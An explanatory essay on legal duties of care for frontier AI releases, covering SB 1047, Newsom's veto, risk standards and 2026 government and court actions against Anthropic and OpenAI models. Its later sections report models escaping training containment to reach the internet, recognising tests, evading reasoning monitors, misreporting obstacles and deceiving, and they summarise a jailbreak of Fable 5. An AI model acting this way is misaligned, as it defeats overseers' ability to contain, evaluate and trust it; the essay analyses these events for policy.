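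The prohibition on release was a much bigger obstacle. The bill required developers' tests to account for changes that other people might make after release, expressly including the removal of safeguards. An open-weight developer therefore had to judge how dangerous its model would be without any safeguards.

In the trillion-dollar example from the discussion of the Hand formula, a safeguard that halves the risk makes it reasonable to release the model on the company's servers up to an original risk of 0.39%. If users can remove the safeguard, it prevents almost nothing, so an open release that is also worth $2 billion fails the test once the risk exceeds 0.2%. Between those two figures, reasonable care would allow the company to sell access to the model but not to publish its weights.

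Academic researchers, most of them at the University of California, warned that the bill would discourage open releases, according to CalChamber (2024). Ball saw another deterrent in the final text, which required developers to send the Attorney General a yearly assessment of the risk that their protocols were insufficient. He thought that open-weight developers would in effect have to state every year that their models were less secure than closed ones, and that this would be used against them. House Science Committee Democrats doubted that the restrictions would achieve much, because Californians could download a modified model published in another state.

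A developer can meet a standard of care and still release an open-weight model if the model lacks the dangerous ability. The developer could pay experts to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, as the early drafts expected, and publish the weights if the experts couldn't make it dangerous. It might leave certain biological research out of the training data. It could also offer the model on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, so that outsiders had time to find abilities its own tests had missed. If equally capable weights were already public, one more release might add little risk.

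None of this helps if the tests show that the model could give a novice substantial new help in killing thousands of people. The developer can't take further precautions after publishing the weights, and the ones it took beforehand have failed to show that the model is safe. Unless the chance of someone using the model this way were extremely small, reasonable care would probably mean keeping the weights private.

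The critics were right that the bill amounted to a ban on open release for that kind of model, even after the August amendments. It did not ban open-weight models in general, or stop a company from offering the same model with safeguards on its own servers. Brookings adds that the bill's effect on open release matters only to the extent that it goes beyond ordinary negligence law. One important difference is that the bill would have let the Attorney General go to court before anyone was hurt.

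### Perjury, penalties and cautious lawyers

When executives can't tell what a law requires and the penalties are severe enough, their lawyers may well advise against going ahead. Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument in August 2024. The bill then required a senior officer to describe, under penalty of perjury, the harms a model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them. The firm argued that officers might face criminal charges for leaving out a dire but unlikely outcome. It predicted that lawyers would therefore tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the statements less informative, and that start-ups would suffer most because they would have to hire expensive outside counsel.

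Ball's first article claimed that whoever signed the paperwork would be guilty of a felony if they turned out to be wrong about a model's safety. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. These claims were false, because perjury in California requires a statement that the speaker knows is untrue. The March text also excused a developer that had wrongly judged its model safe, if it had acted in good faith, reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

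The milder claim, that the threat of prosecution would make executives nervous, was reasonable. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that perjury requires wilfulness, but an engineer would understandably dislike swearing to an estimate of catastrophic risk. The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, along with the courts' express power to order a model deleted or fully shut down, which the firm had also complained about.

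An amendment that Anthropic had requested also made fines harder to impose. Brookings calls it the most significant amendment and says that the Attorney General could no longer sue over careless practices until harm was imminent or had occurred. But the final text applies that condition to the main fines and not to injunctions, which it lists separately. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Releasing a model that could help kill thousands of people would probably qualify.

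Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the standards remained "murky". Ball argued that nearly every model could be tricked into giving instructions for a cyberattack, and that courts would decide unpredictably which instructions were "precise" enough to count. This leaves out the rest of the definition, under which instructions counted as a critical harm only if they led to an attack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

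Ball also feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability", because a good safety plan was only one of several things a jury could consider. That goes too far, since under strict liability a developer is liable however careful it has been. But the worry has some basis, because the bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable, and that prohibition didn't mention how hard the developer had tried to reduce the risk. A careful company that misjudged the risk could have broken the law, and jurors who had just seen a catastrophe might find it hard to believe that the risk had ever been reasonable.

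### Guidance that might become law

At first, the bill would have made official guidance binding. The March text would have required developers without a positive safety determination to implement all "covered guidance". This included advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and from a new state Frontier Model Division, as well as industry best practices and standards commonly recognised by experts in universities and nonprofits. Ball sarcastically questioned whether these sources would always agree.

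From June, the bill only required developers to "consider" guidance. The August amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and assigned the guidance to an existing state agency, supervised by a nine-member board. Ball predicted that the guidelines would still become rules in practice. That seems plausible, because a company that ignored official advice and then had an accident would have to justify that choice to a jury. But the guidelines would stop releases only if they set a standard that developers couldn't meet, and Ball gave no reason to expect that.

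Critics might have made more of the audit requirement in the Assembly committee's amendments. From 2028, every developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. If no auditor had been willing to sign, the developer could not have released the model, so the certificate was effectively a licence. The committee nevertheless insisted that the bill was not onerous, created no state licensing regime and did not ban models above a certain size. It described the prohibition on release as a measure for "extreme cases". The August text replaced the certificate with a yearly audit that didn't have to come before release.

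The committee had also strengthened the prohibition on release. Earlier drafts told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee looked the word up in Merriam-Webster, decided it might only require developers to try their best not to release the model, and replaced it with a plain prohibition.

Ball accepted that AI might one day become so dangerous that releasing it without extensive testing would be "wildly irresponsible". Ball wrote that something like the amended bill would then be among the lightest ways to reduce the danger. The disagreement was partly about whether such models would arrive soon enough to justify a law in 2024.

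### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he didn't call the bill a ban or say that developers couldn't comply.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, doesn't believe this was the real reason. Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" a few weeks earlier, and Mowshowitz thinks he would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered more models.

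In the message, Newsom also criticised the bill for ignoring how people use a model. He said it would have applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. Mowshowitz replies that the bill didn't regulate functions, only whether a model was safe enough to release. That is nearly right, but the bill also covered a developer's own use of a model. A general-purpose model that can help design a weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails, so Newsom's focus on use works better for biased hiring software than for catastrophic risk.

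Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act without Congress. But he wrote in his veto message that any law should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named three experts, including Fei-Fei Li, who would help the state develop "workable guardrails".

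## What if no developer can yet show that its model is safe?

Critics of SB 1047 objected that nobody can prove a highly capable model harmless, and concluded that the law shouldn't ask for proof. Some of the people most worried about AI start from the same fact and conclude that nobody should build such models yet. Their argument has three steps:

1. A developer takes care only if it has good evidence, before going ahead, that the remaining risk is acceptable.
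2. For the most capable models, present methods can't supply that evidence.
3. A careful developer of such a model therefore has to stop until they can.

If the argument is sound, an ordinary duty of care already rules out some models, whether or not legislators intended it to.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued that governments should not let anyone build the most capable systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods. Their reason was that a sufficiently capable system of this kind might recognise a test and behave well until the test ended. Testers could give it more realistic opportunities to misbehave, but then the test itself might do serious damage.

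### Does care require evidence of safety?

Negligence law only partly supports the first step, because a developer that took every reasonable precaution may avoid liability even if nobody knew how dangerous its model was. A duty of reasonable assurance, or the EU Code, supports the step much better.

But under the Hand formula, not knowing the risk can be a reason to hold a model back. In the trillion-dollar example, even a release with the safeguard failed the test once the original risk exceeded 0.39%. Suppose half of the credible experts put that risk at 0.01% and the other half at 1%. A developer with no reason to prefer either group should use the average, 0.505%, and keep the model off the market. The possible loss is so large that the higher estimates determine the result, even though half the experts put the risk far below the limit.

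A company could argue that there was little evidence for the 1% figure, and a court might agree. The first step therefore depends heavily on whose estimates the court finds credible, which is hard to predict when the experts have so little data.

### How much can present evidence show?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are a good test of the second step. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument about models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

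The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims are, but that reassurance disappears as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

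Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe undetected misalignment. It also acknowledged that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Either possibility could undermine METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low.

Measuring those abilities is getting harder. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite were 16 hours or longer. METR could still have recognised a much more capable model, but it couldn't have measured the difference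 precisely.

A later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that models might speed up AI research. Its reviewers had much more access, including to extensive non-public data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared in November, so a developer may pass a warning point months before any outsider can tell the public.

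Alignment tests have a further problem, which a little arithmetic makes clearer. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is badly misaligned. A sound model passes the tests 95% of the time, and a misaligned one that doesn't recognise them passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

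If a misaligned model usually recognises the tests and passes 90% of the time, the same result lowers the chance of misalignment only from 10% to 9.5%. For that chance to fall to 0.1%, a sound model would have to be about 111 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. These figures are invented, but Anthropic has admitted to the problem they illustrate. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company warned in its October 2026 securities filing that models can influence the processes used to judge them, which could lead it to deploy models whose behaviour nobody can adequately verify.

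Evidence about misuse is easier to get, because filters should not perform better just because a red team is testing them. The second step is therefore most convincing for loss of control. Even there, METR's reviewers had enough evidence for a best guess that the July models posed little risk, though not enough to be confident. Anthropic could probably have continued with those models under a law that let developers act on their best guess, but perhaps not under one that required reasonable assurance.

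### When OpenAI's safety case failed

OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026, when one of its research models reached the internet during training. The company's safety case assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the training run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

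OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems again to look for others. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to have to pause again in future.

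OpenAI permanently abandoned the model involved. It said that training had already been correctly penalising the behaviour, so the model had got round the restrictions despite being trained not to. Closing the gap in the network could not explain why the model had done this.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the internet. After fixing these, OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

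This is useful evidence about containment, but much weaker evidence about whether the models would try to escape, and the word "trivially" does not rule out routes that take more effort. OpenAI also set the conditions itself, decided that it had met them, and announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had just disclosed other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

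In August, OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This condition was more demanding than the September ones, which a company can satisfy by repairing its systems, because evidence of alignment has to come from the models' behaviour.

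### One model shelved, another released

Poor alignment results also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that tests found more deception than before and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's safety findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI judged that the model met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and applied what it called its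 strongest safeguards yet.

Mowshowitz argues that a similar score means OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. That seems right, though nobody can say how much. The release suggests that a model could meet OpenAI's standard even if it is not clearly better aligned than its predecessor and is harder to monitor in some respects.

### Altman's condition for training

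On 23 September, three days after the internet incident and two days before the pause became public, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He also said that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control (both remarks are in Stanciuc (2026), *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026) gives his wording as an "extremely strong case".

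Altman probably didn't mean the first remark literally. A literal reading would rule out every frontier model, because no developer can reduce the risk to zero. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports that in the same speech he warned the industry against accepting "too much technological risk", which implies that some risk is tolerable.

The second remark is closer to a usable rule, and that rule would be strict. An "extremely strong case" sounds at least as demanding as the "reasonable assurance" in the June 2024 text of SB 1047, and it would also be required before training.

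OpenAI resumed training eight days after the speech. The evidence it published on containment would probably not meet Altman's standard, because OpenAI's previous safety case had just failed on a basic assumption. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a narrower promise to the Council, that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure each technology it releases is safe. The promise does not cover what the company trains and uses internally.

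### Does the developer have to stop?

Even if the evidence is missing, the third step doesn't follow automatically. A company that stops alone may be overtaken by less careful ones, as Anthropic argued when it loosened its own policy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, who had worked for SB 1047, criticised the company for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't provide enough assurance. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

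Yoshua Bengio told members of the Security Council that they should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because the race is "the product of choices" the companies make (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Anthropic's conduct gives him some support. Amodei told Calvin that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. By his account, Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting, but it was still one of the leading developers at the end of the year. An indefinite stop would be much harder for one company to bear.

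A complete stop would also prevent researchers from gathering some of the missing evidence, because they have to run models to study them. In the earlier example, experts were evenly divided over whether the risk was 0.01% or 1%. If the developer never releases the model, society gains nothing from it. Suppose instead that a six-month study, costing society $200 million in delay, would show which group is right. There is an even chance that the study finds a risk of 0.01%, which makes release worth about $1.9 billion, or a risk of 1%, in which case the developer keeps the model back. On average the study is worth $950 million, so reasonable care calls for a pause to carry it out. If no study could settle the question, the developer would have to keep the model back indefinitely.

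But studying a model can be dangerous too, because some safety tests run with the usual safeguards switched off. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access after its models broke into outside systems. That made testing safer but presumably left the company knowing less about how its models behave online. This is close to the dilemma Cohen and colleagues described.

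### A ceiling on the risk

If the law can't demand proof of safety, it could instead limit the probability of catastrophe that a developer may create. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested such a limit for industrial accidents in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regarded an accident killing 50 or more people as an intolerable risk if the probability was above 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. California's SB 53 uses a similar number of victims to define a catastrophe but sets no probability. The lower of Altman's two figures, 0.1%, is five times the British limit.

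A ceiling on risk would let a public body decide how much danger the public should accept, and a company couldn't adjust it just before a launch. It would also be the same for every developer. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues compared had stated a limit of its own.

Nobody can measure whether a frontier model's risk is below 0.02% a year. A company near the limit could probably find a respectable expert who estimates it is lower, and a hostile regulator could find one who estimates it is higher. A limit for each model would also not cap the total risk across models. Twenty models that each carried an independent risk of 0.02% a year would together carry a risk of about 0.4% a year, or nearly 4% over a decade.

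### Marginal risk

Another option is to ask only how much danger a release adds, known as its marginal risk. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, keeping one more model off the market prevents little harm and denies its benefits to everyone else. Marginal risk is also easier to test than absolute risk, because an uplift trial measures it directly.

This standard allows the baseline risk to drift upward. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and the law lets each release raise it by up to a tenth of its level at the time. After 24 releases, which several competing companies could produce in a couple of years, the yearly chance could be almost 1% even though every developer has obeyed the law. Two companies with equally dangerous models could also each justify going ahead by pointing to the other.

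A fixed baseline like OpenAI's prevents the drift, and SB 53's exclusion of other foundation models reduces it. Anthropic addresses it through disclosure. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's risk reports should be candid about absolute risk even when a model adds little to the risk competitors have already created. Readers could then see the total risk rising, though disclosure alone wouldn't stop it.

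Marginal risk is also a poor guide to loss of control. A terrorist needs only one capable model, so a second adds little risk. But if ten companies each run a model that might escape, each model adds a separate chance of an escape, and the presence of the others doesn't reduce it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law often requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test is stricter than weighing costs and benefits equally.

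Under this standard, the developer in the trillion-dollar example would need the $60 million safeguard at a much lower risk. The threshold would fall from 0.012% to 0.0012% if a court treated a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it was more than ten times the expected benefit. The standard's main advantage is that a court can often apply it without a precise probability, by asking which further precautions were available and why the company didn't take them. Engineers can usually answer those questions, and the duty becomes stricter as they invent better methods.

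OpenAI's restart in October looks like a rough version of this approach, since the company searched for weaknesses, fixed those it found and carried on. But a developer may take every practicable precaution and still face an enormous risk, and this standard alone would let it proceed. British regulators deal with this by treating some risks as intolerable, whatever it costs to reduce them. For frontier models, that would mean going back to a ceiling on risk, which nobody can yet measure.

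### One step at a time

A developer could also produce the missing evidence as it goes. It might train a smaller model before a larger one, use the larger one internally under close monitoring, give it to selected partners, and release it to the public only if each stage went well. Anthropic followed the later stages with Mythos, and OpenAI followed the earlier ones with its smaller training runs in August. Of the four standards, this one most directly answers the argument from missing evidence, because a developer that lacks evidence must take a smaller step.

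A staged approach works only if the early stages are safe in themselves and resemble the later ones. The Hugging Face break-in happened at the testing stage. Anthropic warns that tendencies may change suddenly with scale, so good behaviour in a small model may not carry over to a large one. A misaligned model might also pass every stage but the last by behaving well until it had enough access to do serious harm. And a company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them.

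### Halting until safety is shown

Some people accept the whole argument and want development to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter's signatories thought developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks would be manageable. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The Sanders bill would make the ban permanent.

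A collective halt would answer the objection about racing, at least among the companies and countries it covered. It would also place the burden of proof on those who create the risk, which seems fair when the possible victims have no say. Its supporters can now quote Altman's condition for training, and plaintiffs have already cited similar warnings from company leaders in court.

The proposal is weakest on how the halt would end. Scientists have disagreed about the dangers of AI for years, so a halt that can end only with broad consensus could last indefinitely, even if the evidence improved greatly. Supporters would need to say what evidence would be enough and who would judge it. They would also need governments to enforce the halt, but President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

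METR's findings only partly support these campaigners. If Anthropic's July models were safe mainly because their capabilities were limited, the case for stopping is strongest for more capable future models. Developers would have to recognise, before building such a model, that limited capabilities would no longer keep it safe, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed one of its own early warning thresholds by July.

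## What happened when governments and courts were asked to stop a model?

In 2026 the US Commerce Department, two White House offices, nine state attorneys general and a group of nonprofits each tried to stop or delay frontier models. None of them had a law written for that purpose, so they used export controls, informal requests and consumer protection law. By early December only the federal government was known to have stopped anything, once with a legal order and once with an informal request.

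### An order about foreign nationals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave only a small number of Project Glasswing partners access to it, for defensive cybersecurity.

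On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report describing how its researchers had got past some of the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day, mostly from unnamed sources. Officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to someone at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

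News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but Lutnick did not order Anthropic to switch anything off.

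The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. With a few weeks' notice, the company might have built such checks and kept its American customers. The restriction on foreigners became a de facto shutdown as much because of the lack of notice as because of the rule itself.

### Is using a model an export?

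Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a company, by letter, to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither was clearly a fit. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce said in three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce lacked it. The regulation also concerns particular countries, while the order applied to Canadian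 and Chinese customers alike.

The government's best reply is probably that a model can be distilled, meaning that someone can send it huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares models with ordinary software. Under the rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, is not an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model an export.

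Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. The legal question could therefore come up again the next time Commerce uses this power.

### What was wrong with Fable 5?

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the danger, so the reasons come from later statements and unnamed officials. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears that China could obtain the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had warned Anthropic about a jailbreak and that Dario Amodei refused to fix it. White House officials described the export controls as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

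Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, gave a more official account to a House committee in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, was responsible for such assessments. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, and said none had to.

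Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious, arguing that it added little marginal risk. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, agreed that the response was out of proportion. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government hasn't published an assessment to compare with it.

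Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's suggestion that government testing justified the order. Perhaps officials thought that even very strong safeguards were too weak for this model. A jailbreak can only release abilities that the model has, and the model behind Fable 5's filters was the most capable at hacking yet released. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, Amazon's finding mattered more as a sign that someone might later find something worse than for what it exposed.

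Anthropic responded on the day of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), raising the same kind of objection that critics had raised to SB 1047. The company said that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

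Anthropic is right about that standard, but the government doesn't seem to have held to it, judging by how the controls ended.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded model, stayed off the market for longer. This makes some sense if officials were worried about who could use the technology, because they could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

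Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Before that, the company had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

That is good but far from perfect. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts might alert its monitors. The government accepted this level of protection, so its standard did not require zero jailbreaks.

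Commerce based its decision to lift the export controls on Anthropic's agreement to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce can restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic says its commitments include early government access to its most capable models and their safeguards, computing power for government research, and staff to work alongside the testers.

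The stop was prompted by one flaw in one product, but it led to obligations covering products that didn't exist yet. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick publicly said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Yet the executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing.

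Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It said this order did not meet those criteria.

### The request that delayed GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model was ready while Anthropic's were still restricted. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners. Quartz (2026) reports that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that there were 20 partners. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer.

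In OpenAI's own tests, the flagship version of GPT-5.6 did not reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had planned a broad release and said government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and network defenders.

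CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The restrictions ended with the public launch on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the outcome a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

That seems to be legally correct. OpenAI could have ignored the request without breaking any licensing rule. But the request came only weeks after Anthropic had turned down a similar one and lost two models within hours. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. A company in that position has little real choice. It also has less to challenge in court, because an informal request comes with no legal grounds for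 a judge to examine.

### What a court must find before it stops a model

Anyone who wants a court to stop a model has to ask for an injunction, an order to do something or to refrain from it. A court can grant a permanent injunction once the claimant has won the case, or a temporary one while the case is still going on. A temporary injunction restrains a defendant that hasn't yet lost, so the claimant usually has to show four things:

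1. The claimant will probably win.
2. Without the order, the claimant will probably suffer irreparable harm, which means harm that money can't put right later.
3. That harm outweighs the harm the order would do to the defendant.
4. The order is in the public interest.

Courts word and combine these requirements differently. The US Supreme Court used this version in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about naval sonar and marine mammals, and held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough.

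The second requirement makes it harder to prevent a catastrophe. In the trillion-dollar example, a 1% risk was high enough to make releasing the model careless, but a harm with a 1% chance isn't likely in the ordinary sense of the word. A judge could therefore agree that the release would be careless and still refuse to stop it.

The judge might get around this by treating exposure to the risk as itself a harm. A claimant is safer pointing to harm that has already happened and will probably happen again. This may be one reason the states suing OpenAI write so much about teenagers, bad medical advice and past hacking incidents, even where their most drastic requests concern models that nobody has built yet.

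State officials often face an easier test for getting an injunction than private claimants do, because many consumer protection statutes expressly let officials ask for one, and Florida is relying on this.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

In June, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and Altman in a state court in Highlands County (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). Prosecutors had already reviewed ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back.

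On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing any AI models without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He also made narrower requests that OpenAI stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, collecting young children's data without proper notice, misrepresenting how safe and accurate the chatbot is, and prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

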